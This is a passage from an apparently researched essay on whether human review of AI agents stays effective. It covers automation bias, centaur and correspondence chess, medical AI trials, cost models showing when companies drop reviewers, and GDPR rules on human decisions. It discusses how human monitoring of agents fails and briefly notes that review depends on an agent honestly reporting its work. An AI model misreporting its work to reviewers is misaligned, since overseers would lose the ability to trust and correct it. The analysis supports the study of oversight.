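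The evidence that supervising agents damages skill is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts, including a blog and a Reddit post, and on a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. We can infer little from this finding about how well those people would check an agent's work a year later.

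*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared losing the skills they needed to write and criticise code. Others said Claude had let them learn areas of programming they had avoided. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a danger only somebody with experience would have recognised. More than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. These are the opinions of people who work for Claude's developer, and nobody tested their skills.

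Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. The difference is real, but people may adapt in other ways. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often.

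### Do the remedies work?

Several of the paper's remedies deliberately add extra steps. The user might have to record an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Those who had to decide first, wait, or ask for the advice followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw the advice with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, which is a problem for a company whose users can switch to a competitor. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought. Choosing ingredients is a short task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra steps would still work after dozens of prompts in a day.

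Rotation also has some experimental support. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) asked people to monitor an automated engine display while doing two other flight tasks. At first they detected few of the automation's failures. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards detected significantly more failures than those who had only watched. This supports Bainbridge's suggestion of a period of manual control in each shift, at least as a way to restore attention.

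In the Polish study, however, the doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without the software after it arrived, which is far more unaided practice than most companies would give the users of an agent. If the software caused the fall in their detection rate, alternating between aided and unaided work did not prevent it. Regular practice may still help people who would otherwise get none, as simulator sessions help airline crews.

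Mitchell and colleagues also suggest testing reviewers by planting errors in an agent's work. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors may avoid this problem if reviewers know some errors are tests. They may also make real errors easier to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. A manager can also use the test results to decide when a reviewer needs a break. But this means monitoring employees closely, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could use the same records to judge employees' performance.

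Many of these remedies require several people. Rotations and shifts need colleagues, and so does another of the paper's proposals, that nobody should review work they stand to benefit from. In most of the agents' pull requests that Vaughan describes, one developer did all the reviewing and was probably also the person who wanted the change.

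## Does a person make a capable system's decisions better?

A supervisor who stays alert can still make a good system's decisions worse by overruling it when it is right. If accuracy is the aim, keeping the person makes sense only when the two together do better than the machine alone. Researchers call it complementarity when the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone. Chess players have tested for it since the 1990s, because a game has a clear result and a chess program (an "engine") can play with or without a person.

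### Centaurs

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format Kasparov proposed and called Advanced Chess. Each player had a PC running a chess program. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but this match ended 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explains that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match showed that an engine can narrow the gap between two people, but it could not show whether people improved an engine's play, because neither player faced an engine playing alone.

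"Freestyle" chess tournaments, which began in 2005, allowed that comparison because any mix of people and computers could enter. In the first tournament, the mixed teams, which players called centaurs, beat even Hydra, a chess supercomputer. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, using three ordinary computers. They were rated 1685 and 1398, and some of the grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher.

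The two described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked up to three candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each player then explored different lines, and they compared the evaluations of the promising ones from two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They knew which kinds of position each engine evaluated poorly. Kasparov concluded that a good process had beaten both stronger players and stronger computers.

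One tournament is weak evidence for that conclusion. Three of the final's four games were draws. The amateurs won the other with an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of practice games, using a sharp move he had found in a correspondence game months before. Their ratings understated their knowledge, some of which their engines lacked.

### When did the help run out?

The centaurs' lead was never overwhelming. In 2007 a 32-processor computer playing alone came first in the stage before the sixth freestyle final, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), though centaurs then dominated the final. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, later used a newer engine to grade 850 freestyle performances and a similar number by computers alone from the same years. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, centaurs took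 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched the newer engine's preferred move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. The grading engine rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had, so it may have marked some good moves as mistakes.

*What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post by the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution, discusses why the lead might disappear. A person can tell an engine where to look and how long to think, set traps in the opening, and notice where two engines disagree. Most of this gets harder as engines improve, and choosing which engine to trust gets harder when neither has an obvious weakness. Some players already thought that people added nothing in ninety-minute games, although they still helped when they had a day for each move.

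A tournament the next year tested games of about that length. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) reported that after 18 of the 29 rounds centaurs led unaided engines by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. If the two sides were equally strong, the decisive games would split at least that unevenly about one time in ten. The centaurs also played White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. Counting the two colours equally lowers their score from 55.7 per cent to about 54.4. Against one private engine on powerful hardware they broke even, with 4 wins, 22 draws and 4 losses.

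Human judgement sometimes failed because players trusted their engines too much. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, passed up a winning queen check because his engines rated it no better than a safe exchange of pieces. His opponent saw the check in a different engine's analysis on his own screen and said nothing until the game was over.

By 2014, a person added little at tournament speed, and engines have improved greatly since. Nobody can say exactly when human help stopped making a difference, because sponsors stopped paying for the tournaments that tested it. In a short history of the format, the player Ozymandias (2019) lists only two notable freestyle events after 2010, in 2014 and 2017.

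### The correspondence players

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and their international federation, the ICCF, lets them use engines. If people still help anywhere in chess, it should be here. A writer in the ICCF's magazine argued that they do, because when both players have engines, neither gains an advantage from them and the stronger human wins.

Almost all games in recent championships have been draws. Tani's 2025 *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* records 126 draws in the 136 games of the 33rd world final, which took nearly three years. The other ten games were wins only because the former champion A. S. Dronov died, and the ten opponents who gained those points shared the title. Tani's 2026 report, which has the same title, records that players in the next final had finished 54 per cent of their games by August 2026, all of them draws.

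Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, thinks the change came with engines based on neural networks. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes an earlier win in which the engines of the day favoured a move that led to a drawn endgame. He found a different move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In the world final he won only two games, one of them because his opponent made a clerical error. He thought people's main remaining hope was to manoeuvre very slowly in blocked positions. He tried this in one game and needed 37 moves to provoke a single pawn advance. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a draw.

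The draws show that people can no longer add enough to win, but they don't prove that people contribute nothing. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, two excellent teams will draw whether or not the people in them matter. If an unaided engine entered the championship and lost games that the human players draw, that would show that people still contribute.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

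A simple example shows what a person must do to improve a machine's decisions. Suppose the machine answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 per cent of the time, while the person is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72 per cent of cases, only the machine in 18, only the person in 8, and neither in 2. The person has the last word, but this matters only in the 26 per cent of cases where the two disagree.

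Let a be the share of the 18 per cent in which the person sides with the machine, and b the share of the 8 per cent in which the person overrules it. The team's accuracy is

0.72 + 0.18a + 0.08b.

If someone sides with the machine at a fixed rate q, whatever the case, then a = q and b = 1 − q, and the formula becomes 0.80 + 0.10q. Their combined accuracy therefore never exceeds the machine's own 0.90, and it falls towards the person's 0.80 as q decreases.

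To do better, the person has to be more willing to overrule the machine when it is wrong than when it is right. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, about 57 per cent of the person's overrulings are correct and the team reaches 91.2 per cent. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, the person can still tell good answers from bad to some extent, but only about 43 per cent of their overrulings are correct and the team falls to 88.6 per cent. On yes-or-no questions, a person improves the machine's accuracy exactly when more than half of their overrulings are correct.

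That gets harder as the machine improves, because the person has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. In the table, the person is still 80 per cent accurate, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, and only the machine's accuracy changes.

| Machine alone | Cases in which only the person is right | Team | Effect of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 86.4% | +6.4 points |
| 90% | 8% | 91.2% | +1.2 points |
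| 95% | 4% | 93.6% | −1.4 points |
| 98% | 1.6% | 95.0% | −3.0 points |

This person stops helping once the machine passes about 92 per cent, without having become any less careful or skilled.

Assuming that errors are independent favours the team. If the person and the machine tend to err on the same cases, so that both are wrong in 6 per cent of cases instead of 2, the person can correct the machine in only 4 per cent. The team in the second row then scores 89.6 per cent, slightly worse than the machine alone.

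A person can be useful without settling the disagreements. In the original example, the person and the machine agree in 74 per cent of cases, and when they agree they are right 97 per cent of the time. An organisation could accept those answers and send the rest to somebody else, provided the person answers before seeing the machine's answer. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Ioannidis and Hemkens, 2024) tested this kind of deferral on grading medical studies. Language models alone did worse than people. On a checklist for how fully a review reports its methods, a person and a model together were 89 to 96 per cent accurate after deferring 25 or 35 per cent of the items. On a more complex tool they deferred over 70 per cent, which would leave most of the work to a second person.

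### A hundred experiments

In most experiments, people have overruled the machine too poorly or too rarely to do better than it did alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

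A company that compares its staff's decisions with and without an AI system will therefore usually find that the system helps. To find out whether the system would do better alone, the company would have to test that too.

The average combines two very different results, which fit the arithmetic. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. In sorting photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 alone and 69 with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Someone who sided with the AI in a random 78 per cent of disagreements would also have scored 69, so that score is no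 evidence that people could tell which of the AI's answers about the reviews to trust.

The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of answers, the person and the AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as text or an image, the pair did 0.19 better. That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks contain routine parts, which the AI can fill in while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI both did the whole task, and then the person chose. Only three experiments gave them separate parts from the start.

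Explanations of the AI's answer made no significant difference, and neither did showing how confident it was, although designers often propose both as remedies.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pairs. Picking the better of the person's and the AI's measured scores tends to favour whichever was lucky, and an employer may not know in advance which will be better. The experiments also left out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone. But the AI systems tested date from before the middle of 2023, and models have since overtaken people at many more tasks. Those tasks now fall into the group where pairs did worst.

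### Doctors with AI

Radiologists and an AI system often look at the same image, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested radiologists on chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, which were more accurate than about two thirds of the radiologists. Seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, because it improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, and treated the two as separate evidence although both came from the same image. The patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did improve their accuracy. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have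 a radiologist read it with the AI's help.

A Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 105,000 women divided the work in roughly that way (Hernström et al., 2025). In the AI group, software rated each mammogram's risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms and two read the riskiest, with the software's marks to help. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and the AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings. This is strong evidence that software can replace many second readings, which is useful while demand for radiologists keeps growing. The trial had no group without radiologists, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist added to the software.

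*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases, and also tested GPT-4 alone. Doctors who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references scored a median of 76 per cent for their reasoning, and those with only the references scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. However, the researchers had written its prompt carefully, while the doctors had no training in using it. The cases also left out much of a doctor's work, because somebody had already examined the patients and chosen what to write down.

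A better procedure closed most of the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI diagnose cases separately, and the AI then set out where they agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, but its lead over the pairs was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives no sign that the clinicians improved the AI's diagnoses, though it does not prove that they made them worse.

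Newer systems have a much larger lead. Microsoft's MAI-DxO asks questions and orders tests step by step, while several AI "doctors" debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system solved 83 per cent of very hard cases from a medical journal, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. The physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases as hard as the journal's. The study compared AI with doctors and did not test the two together. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not measure what happens to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

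### Knowing something the machine does not

As models improve, the case for keeping a person to catch their errors gets weaker, unless the person knows something the model does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, however accurate it usually is. People may also want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone who must answer for it.

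Such knowledge can improve even a very accurate model's decisions. Suppose a model is right 98 per cent of the time, and a doctor overrules it in one case in a hundred, only after learning a relevant fact that the model lacks. If three quarters of those overrulings are correct, accuracy rises to 98.5 per cent. The doctor in the table's last row overruled the same model on general judgement and lowered accuracy to 95 per cent.

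This also explains several of the human successes. Cramton and Stephen had prepared an opening that their opponents did not expect, and the radiologists improved when they read the patient's history. But a hospital can also give a model the history and a recording of the conversation with the patient. The doctor then loses those advantages over the model, though some facts will still reach only the person in the room. A hospital could find out how often this happens by asking doctors to write down the new fact whenever they overrule the model, then checking how many of those decisions were correct.

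## Why does economic pressure remove the person?

A doctor who overrules a model only because of new facts may improve its decisions, but the hospital has to pay for the doctor's time and patients have to wait for the review. Reviewers also block some actions that were fine. An organisation can therefore lose money on a reviewer even if the reviewer makes its decisions more accurate.

### When review pays for itself

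Suppose a company's AI agent changes the code of a payment system, and an engineer must approve each change. Let p be the chance that a change contains an error, c the share of errors the engineer catches, and L the company's loss from an error that gets through. Review then saves the company p·c·L per change on average. It costs w in wages and delay. The engineer also wrongly blocks a share f of the correct changes, and each of these blocks costs B. Review pays if

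p·c·L > w + (1 − p)·f·B.

Suppose w is $5 (about five minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour), f is 2 per cent, and B is $50.

| Chance of error | Share of errors caught | Loss per error | Review saves | Review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | $1,000 | $30.00 | $5.95 |
| 0.5% | 60% | $1,000 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.5% | 14% | $1,000 | $0.70 | $6.00 |
| 0.5% | 14% | $20,000 | $14.00 | $6.00 |

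In the first row, the company gains about $24 from each review. Then the agent improves and errs a tenth as often. The engineer is exactly as good as before, but now costs the company twice as much as they save. Solving for p gives the error rate at which review stops paying:

p = (w + f·B) / (c·L + f·B).

With these figures it is about 1 per cent.

The third row adds inattention. People who rarely see an error tend to miss more of them, and Anthropic's testers refused only about 14 per cent of dangerous commands. If an engineer catches 14 per cent of errors, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 4.3 per cent. A company whose engineers have stopped reading carefully therefore has a financial reason to drop reviews while about one change in 23 still contains an error.

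So far L has included only the company's own loss, but an error in a payment system may also cost customers money or expose their data. In the last row, the combined loss is $20,000, and even the inattentive engineer's review prevents $14 in expected losses at a cost of $6. Such reviews would be worth having until the error rate fell to about 0.2 per cent. Between 4.3 and 0.2 per cent, the company saves money by dropping the review, even though the review prevents more in combined losses than it costs.

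Companies can also review too much. When a customer leaves after an error, the company loses business that a rival gains, so the company may spend more on preventing errors than the errors cost society as a whole. This is most likely when customers notice mistakes and can easily switch. When the people harmed never find out who was responsible, or cannot make the company pay, the company will probably review too little.

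At the error rate in the second row, review is still worth its cost for any change in which an error would cost the company more than about $2,000. A sensible company would have the engineer review those changes and let the agent make the rest alone. Mortgage lenders did something similar when software took over ordinary applications and underwriters kept the difficult ones. This works only if a person or program can tell in advance which changes could lead to expensive errors.

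Cost pressure can also lead a company to keep a nominal human review instead of automating fully. An engineer who glances at each change for ten seconds costs about 17 cents per change. If they still catch 14 per cent of errors and almost never block a good change, they save the company 70 cents, so it has no financial reason to remove them.

Adding an automated check reduces the engineer's contribution further. In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught about 5 per cent of those it missed. If a company's check and reviewers performed the same, and its agent made errors in 5 per cent of changes, the reviewers would save the company only about 28 cents a change. At the same error rate, an attentive engineer working without a check saved $30 a change.

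### The limit on speed

Review also limits how much work one person can get through. Suppose a task used to take an engineer an hour. An agent now does it in seconds, but the engineer needs six minutes to check the result, so they can finish at most ten tasks an hour. In general, if people review a share r of the cases, and each review takes a fraction v of the original time, output per person can grow by a factor of at most

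1 / (r·v).

If v is a tenth, the limit is 10 when people check everything and 50 when they check one case in five. A faster agent cannot raise either limit, just as no computer could have made Licklider more than about 6.7 times as fast. Hiring more reviewers increases total output but not output per person.

Checking a smaller share of cases lets many more errors through. If engineers catch 60 per cent of the errors in the work they read, checking everything leaves 40 per cent uncaught, and checking a random fifth leaves 88 per cent. A company that uses the higher limit also produces five times as much, so 11 times as many errors get through as when everything was checked. It can reduce that number by checking the riskiest fifth instead. If that fifth contains 80 per cent of the errors, about 6.5 times as many get through.

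### Agents at Anthropic

Anthropic has studied its own staff working close to this limit. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

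Agents in Claude sessions spent about 80 per cent of the elapsed time waiting for human input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) Fortune article, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Eliminating the waiting would make an average session five times as fast, while making the agents' own work instantaneous would make it only 1.25 times as fast. A company in this position therefore has much more to gain from agents that ask people for less input than from agents that work faster.

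But employees may not have spent all that time thinking about the agent's question. They may have been in a meeting or answering another agent, and an idle agent costs little. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer, notes in the commentary *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

The study also estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the figures by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. For non-technical employees as a whole, it would take about half the working week. A week has 168 hours, so an engineer could not read it all, and one who read for ten hours a week would see about 2 per cent.

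Engineers don't need to read every word to check the work, because they can run tests and much of the output may be drafts and notes leading to a short result. But they still have to find the parts that matter, and the agents were poor at helping with this. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they ask for help with a bleeding finger.

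Employees responded by managing the agents, partly with more agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 per cent, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Some employees built an agent to sort requests from other agents, and some had one agent review another's output. This saves attention, but a person then sees only what an agent has passed on.

The study offers some evidence that quality did not suffer. It compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that people later deleted or reversed agents' code about as often as human code. If agents make no more mistakes than engineers, the company has less reason to check them more carefully. However, this measure misses errors that nobody has noticed, and it includes code that people deleted or reversed because they changed their minds. The engineers also chose when to adopt agents,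 which makes the comparison less reliable.

Anthropic is also an unusual employer. Its staff have early access to its models, and one of them described an "eternal pressure" to move quickly and use Claude for everything. The company also sells the agents, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing. These doubts affect the reading times, which depend mainly on simple counts, less than they affect Anthropic's suggestion that other companies will follow the same path.

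### Who will review in ten years?

The same study found that junior employees fell from 27 to 9 per cent of Anthropic's new technical hires, and from 21 to 14 per cent of its technical staff. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently. Junior engineers usually carry out well-defined tasks, which agents can increasingly do.

Hochstein objects that senior engineers start as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of people with the judgement it wants. Bainbridge reported the same worry about process plants, whose first supervisors had learned by running the plants by hand.

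No single company has much reason to solve this problem. Suppose training a beginner costs $100,000 and makes them worth $300,000 more to any employer. If a rival will probably hire them away at close to their full value, the company that trained them gets little back. This was true before AI, but beginners used to cover part of the cost of their training by doing routine work. When an agent does that work for a few dollars, the company has to cover the full cost itself. The loss of future reviewers is therefore another expense that each company leaves out of its calculations.

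### Review in other companies

Most companies have not reached Anthropic's ratio of agents to people, but review already holds some of them back. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026, to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers added 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pull requests.

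The firms did not finish significantly more work. Chen and Stratton measured this by the number of planned tasks and projects completed, and could rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. This suggests that reviewers were finding more to object to, rather than approving everything, and that their care was delaying the extra code.

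Chen and Stratton estimated the effect of adoption by firms rather than by individual engineers, so engineers who rarely used the tools probably make the coding gains look smaller. Agents have also improved since March. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November update with data up to August 2026 and reads it as still supporting the view that AI writes code faster than developers can read it.

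Some companies with this problem move people into review. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that some companies moved staff to tasks the models could not do, including code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions. This is evidence against the simple rule that companies remove people wherever they slow a machine down. But the companies were all Anthropic's customers, and the researchers chose them for variety, so the interviews cannot show how common this response is.

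Even these companies may not keep the reviewers for long, because their jobs are safe only while AI models are bad at reviewing code. If review becomes the slowest and most expensive part of making software, an AI that can do it becomes the most valuable thing for the companies to buy next.

In MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, a book excerpt, the entrepreneurship lecturer Paul Cheek argues that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that insist on human approval for decisions a machine "could have made yesterday". Cheek does not mean every decision. The review-cost example shows why competition makes such advice hard to ignore. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, a company that drops its attentive engineer saves about $3 a change and can charge less than a rival that keeps one. If each error costs everyone together $20,000, the people affected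 are then a net $54 or so worse off per change. A rival that keeps its engineer cannot prevent this harm if its customers leave for the cheaper company. In 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen made a related argument that competition tends to lead AIs that act to displace AIs that only advise.

### Do firms automate more than is efficient?

Economic pressure can remove the person even if nobody prefers machines to people, but several economists think companies and governments do favour automation, even where it saves little. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that American taxes on labour were 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The effective tax on equipment and software was about 10 per cent in the 2010s, and about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. Part of the reform's tax relief for equipment later shrank, but Congress restored it in 2025.

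Suppose a worker can do a task for $100 before tax and a machine can do it for $110. If taxes add 30 per cent to the worker's cost and 5 per cent to the machine's, the company would pay $130 for the worker or $115.50 for the machine. It buys the machine, even though the machine uses more resources. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that an ideal set of taxes would raise employment by about 4 per cent. Economists who favour low taxes on investment reply that investment raises productivity, and eventually wages, so the estimate depends on how strongly companies respond to each tax.

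Taxes on wages probably give companies less reason to remove human reviewers than errors whose losses fall on other people. In a hypothetical case where tax makes up $1 of the $5 cost of a review, abolishing the tax would lower the error rate below which review isn't worth its cost from about 1.0 to 0.8 per cent. Making the company pay for the whole $20,000 loss from an error instead would lower it to 0.05 per cent. Taxes can add only a fraction to the wage, while the harm to other people can be many times the company's own loss.

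Brynjolfsson's argument is also partly about tax, but mainly about power. He calls the danger the "Turing Trap", after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. As machines become better substitutes for workers, he argues, workers lose bargaining power to the people who control the machines, who then have little reason to change direction. According to Stanford HAI, he thinks that augmentation has larger benefits because most progress has come from doing new things, and that too many managers and engineers overlook this.

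One possible reason companies need persuading to choose augmentation, even if it pays better, is that they don't receive the whole payoff. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson imagine two tools for aircraft mechanics, one that directs an untrained worker through each repair and one that helps a trained mechanic diagnose the fault. Suppose the diagnostic tool adds $20 an hour in value, but the mechanic, now harder to replace, gets a raise of $12. The company gains $8. The other tool adds only $5 but lets the company pay $10 less in wages, so the company gains $15 and will choose that tool even though it creates a quarter as much value.

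In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson asked the US government to remedy this by taxing labour and equipment more equally, giving workers a say in how employers introduce AI, and paying for research on tools that complement human skill. The last proposal depends on officials being able to recognise such tools before anyone has used them.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb doubt that they can. A government that wanted only augmentation might have discouraged the digital maps that devalued London taxi drivers' skill but let many more people earn money by driving. The November interviews contain a similar case, in which automating programming augments people who can't program. According to Faisal, coding agents let employees in sales, operations and finance build tools that had once needed a developer. In Anthropic's 2025 survey of its own staff, 27 per cent of the work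 they did with Claude was on tasks nobody would have done otherwise.

But a salesperson who builds a tool this way usually cannot read its code. They can judge whether it produces the right list of customers, but will probably miss a fault that exposes the list to strangers. Automating one task can therefore make many people more capable while putting them in charge of work they cannot check.

Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, partly blame the culture of computer science, which they think favours automation for reasons beyond profit. They want researchers to build "white box agents" that would show people their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps. They imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to produce finished programs that only a computer can read. Engineers there could accept or reject a program but could not easily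 correct it. Unger and Narayanan think AI for many other professions is close to this, because few records exist of how lawyers or doctors reach their results.

Such a design could make review cheaper. If clearer output halved the cost of the engineer's time to $2.50 a change and raised the share of errors caught from 60 to 90 per cent, review would be worth paying for until the error rate fell to about 0.4 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. This would delay the engineer's removal but not rule it out. The delay also depends on the agent accurately reporting how it did the work.

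### Noble's machinists

The historian David Noble thought that cost was often not the real reason. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 1984) is a history of automatic metal-cutting machine tools in the United States after the Second World War. Engineers had two ways to automate these tools. With "record-playback", a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape. The machine then replayed the tape to make copies. With "numerical control", programmers in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and sent them to the shop floor on tape.

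Record-playback kept the machinist's skill at the centre of the work. Companies including General Electric developed it in the 1940s but did little with it. Numerical control, which engineers at MIT developed with money from the US Air Force, became the standard. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control largely because it moved decisions about how and how fast to cut the metal from machinists to people managers could control more easily. Many of the machinists belonged to unions, and managers had long suspected them of holding back production.

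Numerical control also had technical advantages. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, which a machinist could hardly cut by hand well enough to record. Programmers could change a tape when the design changed, or send a copy to another factory. These are good reasons to develop numerical control for wings, but weaker reasons to neglect record-playback for simpler parts. The Air Force also bought numerically controlled machines for its contractors, so for some years the method did not have to pay for itself. Noble's history is good evidence that the cheapest method doesn't always get adopted, but we can't tell from it how much was due to the managers' wish for control and how much to the Air Force's needs and money.

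Managers did not get all the control they wanted either. Tapes contained mistakes and tools wore down, so operators still had to watch the cutting and adjust it. Noble also described a weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, that had similar equipment and a strong union. Operators there did more of the thinking and routinely corrected the programs at the machine.

Employers are again recording skilled workers. Unger and Narayanan describe a rush to record how people do their jobs and use the recordings to train AI, and cite Meta's study of its own employees as an example. The machinist who recorded a tape was still needed for each new part, because the tape could only repeat the old one. A model trained on thousands of recordings may be able to do work that nobody has recorded, so the employer may not need the worker again. Unger and Narayanan point out that the same recordings could also help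 build agents whose work people can follow and correct. Employers will decide which kind to build. Faisal reports that in the November interviews, automation imposed from above led to fears of surveillance and to resistance from the experts the companies needed to make it work.

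## Do rules that require a human decision keep a human deciding?

The law may require an organisation to keep a human reviewer even when dropping one would save money. Such laws mostly cover decisions that can seriously harm someone, such as refusing a loan or firing a missile. Making the reviewer think is harder than keeping them employed, because a regulator can easily check that somebody approved a decision but not how much attention they gave it.

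### When is a credit score a decision?

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

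Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a bank can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "decline" whenever the software recommends it. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Spain's regulator goes into more detail, according to Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*. It asks whether reviewers understand the system's limits, whether they face pressure not to question it, and whether they get the necessary information in time to use it.

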